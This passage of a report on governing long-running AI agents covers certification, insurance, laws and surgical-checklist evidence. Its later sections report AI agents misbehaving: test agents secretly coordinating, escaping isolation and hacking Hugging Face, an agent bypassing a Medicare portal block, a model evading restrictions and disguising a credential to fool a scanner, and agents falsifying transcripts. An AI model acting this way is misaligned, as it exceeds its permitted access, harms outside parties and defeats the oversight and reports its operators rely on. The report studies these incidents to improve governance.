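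AIUC-1 covers much of what the invoice company needs, including limits on tools, change approval, logging and the integrity of stored logs. But AIUC's summary lists some important controls as optional or supplementary, such as human approval of sensitive actions and mechanisms for human intervention. A certified invoice agent might therefore still make payments without a clerk's approval. Tests are also three months apart, so a vendor that changed models the day after one test could run the new model for almost three months before the next.

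The security executive Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the company seeking the certificate, who is the customer, chooses the auditor and decides which agent to submit. Audit firms that want repeat business have a reason to go easy on their clients. AIUC also has conflicts of interest, because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too high.

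AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict because claims against certified agents would cost them money. The strength of this incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. Traditional insurers back its policies, and Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC's income may include commissions that depend on the insurers having fewer losses. Losing a commission would cost AIUC less than paying the claim itself, so this arrangement would give it a weaker reason to be strict.

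One safeguard is that the audit firm may not also help the client prepare, according to a consultancy's listing on AWS. Clients had little choice of auditor in February 2026, when only one was accredited, but Sensiba has since gained provisional accreditation. AIUC also discloses its commercial interest and says that a certificate should never replace a company's own judgement. It distinguishes certification, which checks a system against set criteria, from an assessment of the system as one company has configured it. No test of the vendor's product would have found the false note in the invoice agent's memory, so the company still has to test its own installation.

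### Putting things right

Norton Packaging's complaint went first to the agent, which replied that nothing was owed. A complaint about an agent should reach a person who can examine the evidence and overrule the agent. That person should first pay Norton Packaging the $54,000 owed on the nine invoices. If the supplier had to borrow that money at 10% a year, for an average of five weeks per invoice, the interest would be about $520, so compensating it for the delay would cost little compared with losing it as a supplier.

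After correcting the supplier record and the agent's notes, the company should search the log for similar mistakes, which may have affected other suppliers with similar names. It should tell any affected supplier, because one that hasn't noticed a missing payment can't complain about it.

### Who pays when the loss is large

Insurance can pay for a loss that a company could not absorb. In February 2026 ElevenLabs obtained a policy that depends on its AIUC-1 certificate. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the policy covers the actions of ElevenLabs' voice agents when customers use them. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) lists the insured risks as data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations, which are false statements a model makes up.

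An invoice agent would need a policy with different wording. Norton Print's email was genuine, and the agent confused two real suppliers, so an insurer could argue that the agent did not hallucinate. If a fraudster had sent the email, the insurer might say that the loss fell under the company's crime policy. The company should ask about both cases, and any limits and exclusions, before it buys cover.

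It should also compare the premium with the benefit of using the agent. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance each year of taking control of the agent and stealing $250,000 before anyone notices. The average loss is $2,500 a year, and the insurer must charge more than that to cover its costs. A premium of $4,000 would use up half of the $8,000 the agent saves. For small, frequent errors, setting money aside is cheaper than buying insurance.

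AIUC's Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that government rules are hard to get right and that AI companies are already retreating from voluntary commitments, so insurance offers another way to reward good practice. A lower premium for vendors that check bank accounts would give them a reason to add the check. But the insurer has to know how much the check reduces losses, and there are few past claims to calculate this from.

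Insurance is harder to price when many companies use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% annual chance of losing $250,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $2.5 million. If the losses all come from one flaw in a model that every company uses, the insurer could have no claims for decades and then owe $250 million in a single year.

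## What do existing laws and standards require?

In December 2023 OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early list of seven practices for people who build and use agents. OpenAI recommended that they check that an agent suits the task, limit its actions and require approval for important ones, give it cautious defaults, keep its activity legible, monitor it automatically, make sure others can trace it to someone, and be able to switch it off. The practices were voluntary, and OpenAI left open how to carry out several of them.

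By late 2026 governments had published far more detailed guidance on agents, but nearly all of it was still voluntary. Binding AI laws mostly cover sensitive uses, such as hiring, and the developers of the most powerful models. Few of their duties apply to a company that uses an agent to pay suppliers, though it must still obey contract, negligence and data protection law.

### Singapore's guidance for companies

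Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) launched the IMDA framework in January 2026. It claimed in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that no other country had a comprehensive guide to help enterprises deploy agents responsibly. The framework creates no legal duties and has no penalties. IMDA groups its advice under four headings, which the invoice company could apply as follows:

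- Assess and limit the risks in advance. The company decides which invoice work suits an agent and how much access the agent needs.
- Make people meaningfully accountable. It names who answers for the agent and which payments a clerk must approve.
- Use technical controls throughout the agent's life. It blocks forbidden payments in software, tests the agent, releases it gradually and keeps monitoring it.
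- Help users to act responsibly. It tells suppliers that they are writing to an agent and gives them a human contact. It also keeps its clerks in practice, so that they can process invoices by hand if the agent fails.

IMDA revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, version 1.5 added a discussion of risks from groups of agents, separated the duties of platforms from those of application builders, and gave more advice on reviewing changes. A review might follow a change in the technology (such as a new model) or the business, a fall in performance, or a new law. IMDA suggests a light review for minor changes, such as refining a prompt, and a full review for a new model or greater autonomy.

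The light review for prompts may not be enough. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, one agent succeeded about a quarter less often because of rewording alone. The invoice company should at least rerun its fixed set of old invoices after editing the agent's instructions.

Some of the new case studies concern lasting authority. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each cycle, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent receives only reference codes in place of salaries and account numbers.

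The finance manager could set a similar ceiling for invoices. If the company normally pays suppliers $800,000 a month, a ceiling of $840,000 would leave at most $40,000 for extra payments. But the ceiling wouldn't stop a genuine payment from going to the wrong account, as Norton Packaging's did.

In Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, an approval can stay in effect after the circumstances that justified it have changed. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy partly compensates by asking again when a later command looks suspicious.

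IMDA recommends giving each agent only the minimum access its task requires, but another of its case studies fits poorly with that advice. Stability Solutions runs 26 agents day and night across almost all its functions, and designed the system to have access to as much information as possible. The company is more careful with Howard, its first agent for outsiders, which has a separate memory and receives outsiders' messages only after employees vet them. The invoice company could feasibly vet 40 supplier emails a day, but this would use up some of the time the agent saves.

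For OpenClaw, IMDA advises companies to avoid using one "all-powerful" agent, to test restrictions by attempting forbidden actions, and to enforce human approval in software because an agent can forget an instruction in its prompt. IMDA also warns against leaving the agent unsupervised for extended periods, which is the framework's most direct advice on long operation, but it does not define "extended". It recommends that an agent's authority end with a session or after a set time, which companies choose.

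### NIST's standards for agents

In the United States, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) supports technical standards written by industry, open protocols for agents, and research on security and identity. It began in February and produces voluntary guidelines.

The identity project that Booth and colleagues outlined the same month considers how companies could adapt existing login standards to agents. One candidate, SCIM, automates the creation and removal of identities across several systems. The invoice company could use it to withdraw the agent's access to the mailbox, the order database and the payment system at once. The project's first phase covers agents inside a company's own systems and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so it would give the invoice company little help in deciding whether to trust an agent that Norton Packaging sent to chase the missing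 payments.

The proposal drew more than 600 responses. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST published ten principles based on them on 27 October. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved when the stakes rise. The agent should be unable to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It also plans to publish a practice guide based on working examples from its laboratory.

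NIST has made less progress on monitoring agents once they are deployed. It reviewed the literature and held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI systems, and found repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring (NIST, 2026).

On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with limited supervision, but companies that deploy agents can use them too. Singapore's framework was published nine months earlier, although National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls the US practices the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about the risks of agents.

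The document uses the term "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the term a recent executive order requires federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. The agencies count an action as instructed if it results from an attacker's hidden instructions, so they would not treat such an action as the primary cause of a control incident.

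This definition is much narrower than the one AIUC proposed to the Financial Stability Board. If the invoice agent found an old password and used it to get around its payment limit, that would be a control incident. If a fraudster's email tricked the agent into paying a false account, that would be a cybersecurity incident. The mix-up between the two Nortons probably fits neither description, because the agent made a mistake while doing its job. A company that used the agencies' definition in its own reporting rules would therefore need another category for ordinary errors.

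ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes practices that assume agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. They include strict lists of permitted network connections, mechanisms for stopping an agent quickly, regular drills and independent external auditors. Organisations should also notify the government and confirm that they have contained an incident before agents resume work.

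One recommendation is to run agents on infrastructure that the organisation uses once and then discards. This works well for a test that starts afresh each time, but the organisation would have to copy the invoice agent's notes, including any false ones, to each new machine.

### How the EU AI Act reaches agents

The European Union's AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are broad enough to include them. The requirements for an agent therefore depend on what it does and which model it uses. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary and is paying for technical help to evaluate their safety and security.

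Transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Article 50 requires a system's provider to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The provider is the firm that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. When the invoice agent emails an employee at Norton Packaging, the email should therefore make clear that an AI sent it. Luna, the shop manager in San Francisco, did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI, but a European version would have to. The Commission adopted guidelines on these rules in July. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* describes them as non-binding but likely to influence enforcement.

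The Act's main requirements for logs, oversight and monitoring apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. One group covers sensitive areas, which the law firm Arthur Cox lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The other includes AI used as a safety component in products such as machines and robots. Ahmadi and Haas (2026) report that the Commission published draft guidelines in May to help companies classify their systems, and that the guidelines add no duties.

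Paying suppliers is not on the list, so the invoice agent is probably not high-risk, even though it can send $50,000 a day to the wrong people. It could fall under the employment category if the company also used it to assess clerks' performance. Luna recruited staff and dismissed one of them, so a similar agent in the EU would very likely be high-risk.

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. Five articles matter most for a persistent agent. In the table, "deployer" means the organisation that uses the system.

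| Article | Duty | What it leaves open for long operation |
|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Whether the log must preserve the agent's memory |
| 14, human oversight | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system | How often somebody has to look at it |
| 26, deployers | Follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months | Who takes over when an overseer leaves |
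| 72, post-market monitoring | The provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime | How often to repeat tests |
| 73, serious incidents | The provider must report within 15 days of becoming aware, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement | Small errors that build up over months |

The six-month minimum is short for an agent with lasting memory. Suppose a recruitment agent writes a false note about a training college in January and rejects the college's graduates until December. A deployer that deletes logs after six months would lose the January entry that explains the note while the agent was still using the note. Other laws may require longer storage. A sensible deployer would keep each log entry for at least as long as the agent keeps any memory based on it.

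The deployer must also tell the provider about a serious incident immediately, and the provider's deadline may start when it receives that report. But serious incidents are limited to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Even if the invoice agent were high-risk, the $54,000 that went to Norton Print would probably not qualify.

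Two other articles address change over time. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life and, if it keeps learning, to limit the risk that its own biased outputs distort its later behaviour. Article 43 requires a provider to repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is roughly an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Replacing a model could qualify, depending on what the provider originally assessed. Notes that slowly accumulate in memory may never amount to a single identifiable modification.

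The Act also treats older systems leniently. If a private company puts a recruitment agent into service before the high-risk duties begin, Article 111 applies those duties only if the agent's design later changes significantly. A long-running agent could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years, while an identical product launched later would have to comply. This gives companies a reason to keep an old design even when a new one might be safer.

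The Commission plans to issue guidance on several of these problems. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists future guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers, on substantial modification, and on responsibilities along the supply chain. It also lists a voluntary template for post-market monitoring.

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and tool use when deciding whether it poses systemic risk, and developers of models that do must manage the risks of agentic use. The invoice company might benefit if its vendor uses a safer model, but these duties do not cover how the company sets payment limits or checks suppliers' accounts.

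Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is whichever is lower.

### State laws and a voluntary accord in the United States

The main state laws on advanced AI concern catastrophes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines by the very large amount of computing used to train them. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

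SB 53 does address autonomy in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or commits what would be theft if a person did it. But the conduct has to threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The largest loss in the invoice example, $250,000 in one week, is 1/4,000 of that damage threshold.

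New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states can therefore demand information from the company that developed the invoice agent's model, but neither law specifies how the invoice company must supervise its agent.

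Two California bills from 2025 concern independent oversight of AI. SB 813, as introduced, would have let independent organisations certify AI systems and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report auditor misconduct. A register would address part of the concern about AIUC-1, where the same company writes the standard and accredits the auditors. Legal protection for certified developers has a drawback, because a certificate describes a product as it was when tested, while an injury may occur after the product has run for months on a different model.

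On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The auditor and committee could serve as Bovens's forum inside a developer, since both can ask questions. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so any consequences depend on the companies and on public pressure.

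### The UK, China and ISO/IEC 42001

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute, and its regulators apply existing law to agents. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives people some protection against significant decisions that a computer makes about them without meaningful human involvement. They have the right to receive information about the decision, contest it and have a person intervene. Norton Packaging could not use these rights because it is a company. A self-employed designer might be able to use them if an agent repeatedly refused to pay her, but she would first have to show that the refusals affected her significantly.

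China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they probably don't cover an agent used only inside a finance department. The measures make service providers responsible for generated content and personal data. They do not regulate how a person delegates authority to an agent or takes it back.

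ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires a policy, defined roles, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and regular management reviews. Companies adopt it voluntarily, though a customer can make it a condition of a contract. Its list of controls includes event logs, monitoring and the reporting of concerns, but the standard, which dates from December 2023, has no specific rules for agents' credentials, memory or delegation. A certificate covers the company's management system, not the reliability of any one agent. The invoice company could be certified and still let its agent change bank details if it had assessed and accepted the risk.

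### The instruments compared

None of these instruments limits how long an agent may run before someone must review it, or requires a check of its memory after a change of owner. The NIST column combines the October principles on identity with the incident practices, and the EU column covers only the high-risk duties.

| | Singapore's framework | NIST's 2026 guidance | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act | White House accord | ISO/IEC 42001 |
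|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Only through a contract |
| In force? | Version 1.5 published May 2026 | Published October 2026 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | California since January 2026; New York from January 2027 | Signed September 2026 | Published December 2023 |
| Identity | A unique identity for each agent, tied to a person, department or supervising agent | A separate identity, traceable to whoever launched the agent | Registration of many systems, but not of each running agent | No rule for agents | No specific rule | No specific rule |
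| Limits on authority | Minimum access, for a limited time | Minimal, temporary and revocable access | Intended purpose and instructions for use | No rule for agents | Left to internal controls | The company sets them |
| Runtime control | Software limits, alerts and human approval | Blocking, containment and shutdown | People can override or stop the system | No rule for customers' agents | Left to internal controls | The company chooses its monitoring |
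| Logs | Complete, with no deletion of failures | Tamper-evident | Automatic; kept for at least six months | No rule for agents' actions | No specific rule | The company decides what to record |
| Incident reports | Internal escalation | Voluntary notice to government | Within 2, 10 or 15 days | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | No specific rule | The company plans its own reporting |
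| Audit | Regular internal checks | Independent external auditors | Conformity assessment, often by the provider itself | Developers disclose how they use outside assessors | External auditor | Internal audit; optional certification |
| Penalties | None | None | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Up to $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations in New York | None | Possible loss of certificate |
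| Silent on long operation | How long an agent may run unsupervised | When to review an agent's accumulated memory | How often to review; logs may expire before memories do | Agents that customers run for months | Handover and renewal of customers' agents | Renewal of an agent's authority |

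## Is there evidence that formal frameworks prevent failures?

Even a detailed, well-written framework may not prevent the failures its authors had in mind. The best-documented agent failures of 2026 happened at OpenAI, which already had a written safety framework, an internal group to apply it and a board committee to oversee safety. These cases show where such arrangements broke down, but not how many other failures they prevented, because prevented failures leave no incident reports. Evidence of prevention has to come from comparisons, and some of the best comes from surgery.

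### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that some accidents happen even though nothing breaks, and that people overlook these when they explain accidents, as they often do, as a chain of events starting with a broken part or a careless person. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its sensors registered the jolt of its legs unfolding, and its software treated that signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air.

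Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, either a person or a program, acts on a process, gets feedback from it, and needs a reasonably accurate picture of its state. Controllers form layers. In the finance department, the clerk controls the agent's large payments, the finance manager controls the clerk's procedures, and the directors control the manager's budget. Information has to travel up through these layers as reliably as instructions travel down.

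In Leveson's scheme, a control can fail in four ways, and the invoice agent could suffer from each:

- It is missing. Nobody phones Norton Packaging about its new bank account.
- It is wrong. The clerk phones the number in the email instead of the one on file.
- It is mistimed. The clerk phones the right number, but only after the payment has gone.
- It ends too soon. The company checks every payment for a month and stops just before the vendor changes the model.

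The last type also includes controls that go on too long, such as a freeze on payments that nobody remembers to lift.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the models as agents in an isolated environment and switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products, so that it could measure their full abilities. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to have no contact with each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

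OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day in August. It describes two months of earlier signs:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for each other in a shared software store | Reports no response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access at around this time |
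| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store and scanned the internal network | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Took the store offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and began closing the known gaps |
| 7 July | Began new test runs | Resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Found another gap and started a new message board | Reports no response |
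| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Reports no response |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Traced an alert to the test, stopped it and informed Hugging Face |

The intrusion began two weeks after staff decided to let the test continue. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

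Part of the problem was poor communication between responders and leaders. The responders who investigated the June alert worked out that agents were using the store as a message board. But OpenAI says that when it repaired the store in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand its significance. They fixed the gaps they knew of and restarted the tests without an accurate understanding of what the agents were doing.

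Under OpenAI's new procedure, automated monitors read the agents' reasoning and actions and send the most serious alerts to security and research staff at any hour. If the staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also specifying who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, whereas under the new procedure they would have needed good evidence that it was safe to continue.

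OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but a different tool raised an alert in June, two weeks before the break-in, and the test continued. The rule for what staff do after an alert may therefore matter more than better monitoring.

No outsider has yet published a test of the new procedure. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days, but their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response or its planned repairs. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings. The investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts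 the team evaluated, though only on a small scale. This is a practical reason to keep an agent's log where the agent can't change it.

### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine. When the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information, the agent bypassed the restriction and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government considered the impact low. The portal was an old, separate system for aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

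OpenAI's delay in reporting the access caused more anger than the damage did. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the access to 18 June (19 June in Australia). OpenAI discovered it in August while reviewing old test runs and emailed the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

Documents that the government later released show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Up to 55 of the 84 days passed before the company knew what had happened, and at least 29 passed afterwards. If a rule had required notice within three days of discovery, the email would have arrived by about 15 August, still 58 days after the event. Only earlier detection could have removed the rest of the delay.

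The email went to an inbox where members of the public report security problems. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed it almost 36 hours later in a daily check. Its staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, the institute only after somebody in the minister's office asked whether the agency had told it. The agency had working procedures for cyber incidents and treated this one like any other low-impact weakness. Those procedures apparently did not prompt staff to tell the institute when an AI agent was responsible.

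Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI has learned to give notice even with partial information. He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email. In that case, any measure of agent incidents that relies on victims' reports would have missed it.

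In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said that OpenAI now monitored its models in real time during tests and had notified New South Wales of a later incident within 48 hours. That is 42 times faster than the Medicare notice, but this compares only two cases, and the 48-hour figure comes from OpenAI. Public attention had also given the company a strong reason to hurry.

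### Pausing and restoring a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, it behaved in ways that tests before deployment had not revealed. In one case, the model was told to post its results only to an internal chat channel, but the instructions for a public competition were to post them on a public website. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and posted the results on the website.

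In another case, a security scanner stopped the model from using a credential to recover other systems' private answers. The model then disguised the credential so the scanner no longer recognised it. Each step might have looked acceptable to a reviewer who saw only that step.

OpenAI paused the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, let users see more of what it was doing, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

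This is the closest published example of a before-and-after test of agent governance, but it is a weak one. OpenAI gives no counts, so "considerably more" could mean a rise from 30% to 60% or from 30% to 95%. The replayed cases involved the same kind of failure the engineers had just worked on. Several safeguards changed at once, so it is impossible to tell which of them helped. OpenAI also ran and graded the test itself.

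The account appeared on 20 July, the day OpenAI's responders linked its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face. So the company had already learned to monitor whole sequences of actions in one part of its work while it ran tests in another part without comparable monitoring. OpenAI explains that it had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning more on internal coding than on research.

### Sorting the failures

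Leveson's four types help show what kind of control was at fault. Sorting failures into these types takes some judgement, because people can often describe the same failure in two ways.

| Type | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Long-running model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Staff did not stop the test after the June alert | No alarm led anyone to stop the agent when it got around the block | No monitor followed the whole sequence of actions |
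| Wrong | The software store, meant to keep agents off the internet, gave them a shared place to write and a way out | OpenAI sent its notice to a general inbox | The scanner recognised an obvious credential but not a disguised one |
| Mistimed | OpenAI stopped the test a week after the intrusion | OpenAI gave notice 84 days after the event | OpenAI withdrew the public results after competitors had copied the method |
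| Ended too soon | The tests restarted before leaders knew about the message board | No clear case | The model forgot instructions during long runs |

Only some of these failures require better technology to prevent. Stopping the test in June, keeping it stopped in July and phoning the right Australian official in August all depended on people who had some of the relevant information. A framework can specify in advance who makes such decisions, what evidence they require and how long they may take.

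A long-running model can lose instructions it was given earlier. Making someone responsible for a rule does not prevent this, so software has to enforce the rule.

### What follows if the developer already had a framework?

OpenAI had several layers of governance before these incidents. Its Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to what its models can do. A Safety Advisory Group assesses the models and the safeguards, and a Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's practices. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that frameworks don't prevent failures.

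There are two other explanations, and they lead to different remedies. One is that the framework did not cover the activity that went wrong. The agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and supporting software from those products reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task by more than a factor of 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI ran these experiments too, after it knew what to look for. If this explanation is right, the remedy is to cover internal tests as carefully as products, since an agent on a test machine can do as much damage as one that a customer uses.

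The other explanation is that the company did not follow its own rules. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit on 16 November 2026, alleges this. It also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these claims. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), a spokesperson replied that OpenAI had notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, and that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem. If a company ignores its rules, adding more will not help much, and the remedy is an outside body that can inspect its conduct and impose consequences.

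Even an accurate count of 80 incidents would not show whether the framework worked. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, so the rate of known losses of control could be lower than 1 in 10 million. But nobody knows what the rate would have been with a weaker framework, or how many incidents the review missed. Testing the framework's effect would require a comparison group without it, or at least good figures from before it was introduced.

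### What happened with surgical checklists

Surgical teams have tested a simple formal procedure in this way, the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical safety checklist. The team goes through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation, asking about allergies and counting the instruments. These steps are all familiar to an experienced surgeon.

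*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports a study of the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to the United States. The researchers recorded the results of 3,733 operations before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 after. The share of patients who died in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8% (from about 56 deaths to about 32), and the share with a major complication fell from 11% to 7%.

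The study compared each hospital with itself before and after the checklist was introduced, with no separate control group, so anything else that improved between the two periods could have contributed to the results. Staff also knew that researchers were watching them, which may have made them more careful. Teams completed all six of the tracked safety steps for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% after. Some doctors doubted that such a modest change in behaviour could almost halve deaths.

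Ontario provided a much larger test when its government required hospitals to report publicly on their use of a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

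The checklist may still have reduced deaths in Ontario, since the result's margin of error runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a slight rise. If the measured change was real, it would mean about 64 fewer deaths in 106,000 operations, enough to justify the few minutes the checklist takes. But the data rule out a fall as large as the one Haynes and colleagues found. Ontario's patients also had a lower risk to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

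Doctors disagreed about the reason. In an editorial published with the study, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that the checklist probably failed because many teams did not really use it. Hospitals reported nearly perfect compliance, but a nurse can tick 19 boxes without the rest of the team listening. The hospitals in the first study had volunteered, and local leaders introduced the checklist to their teams, whereas many Ontario hospitals adopted it because they had to, with little training. On this view, a checklist works when the team uses it properly, which may take more than three months to learn.

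If supporters credit every success to the checklist and blame every failure on poor implementation, no result could count against it. A government can order hospitals to adopt a checklist but can't easily make them take it seriously, so Urbach and colleagues measured what a mandate achieved. The other study answers a different question, and a regulator should care at least as much about the effect of a mandate.

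In a randomised trial in Norway, Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the surgical safety checklist to five specialties in two hospitals, one specialty after another in random order. Specialties that had not yet started served as a comparison, so a general improvement at the hospitals would show up in both groups. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but there were too few to rule out chance. This is good evidence that a formal procedure can prevent harm when people use it, though a trial in two hospitals can't show that every hospital would benefit.

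The comparison with AI agents is limited because a surgical team wants the checklist to work, whereas an agent under pressure to finish a task may look for a way around a control, as OpenAI's agents did. An agent's mistake can also carry over into later tasks, while a mistake with one surgical patient does not usually cause the same mistake with the next. The checklist evidence is most relevant to the people involved in governance, such as clerks who approve payments and on-call staff who respond to alerts.

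### Has anyone tested a framework for agents?

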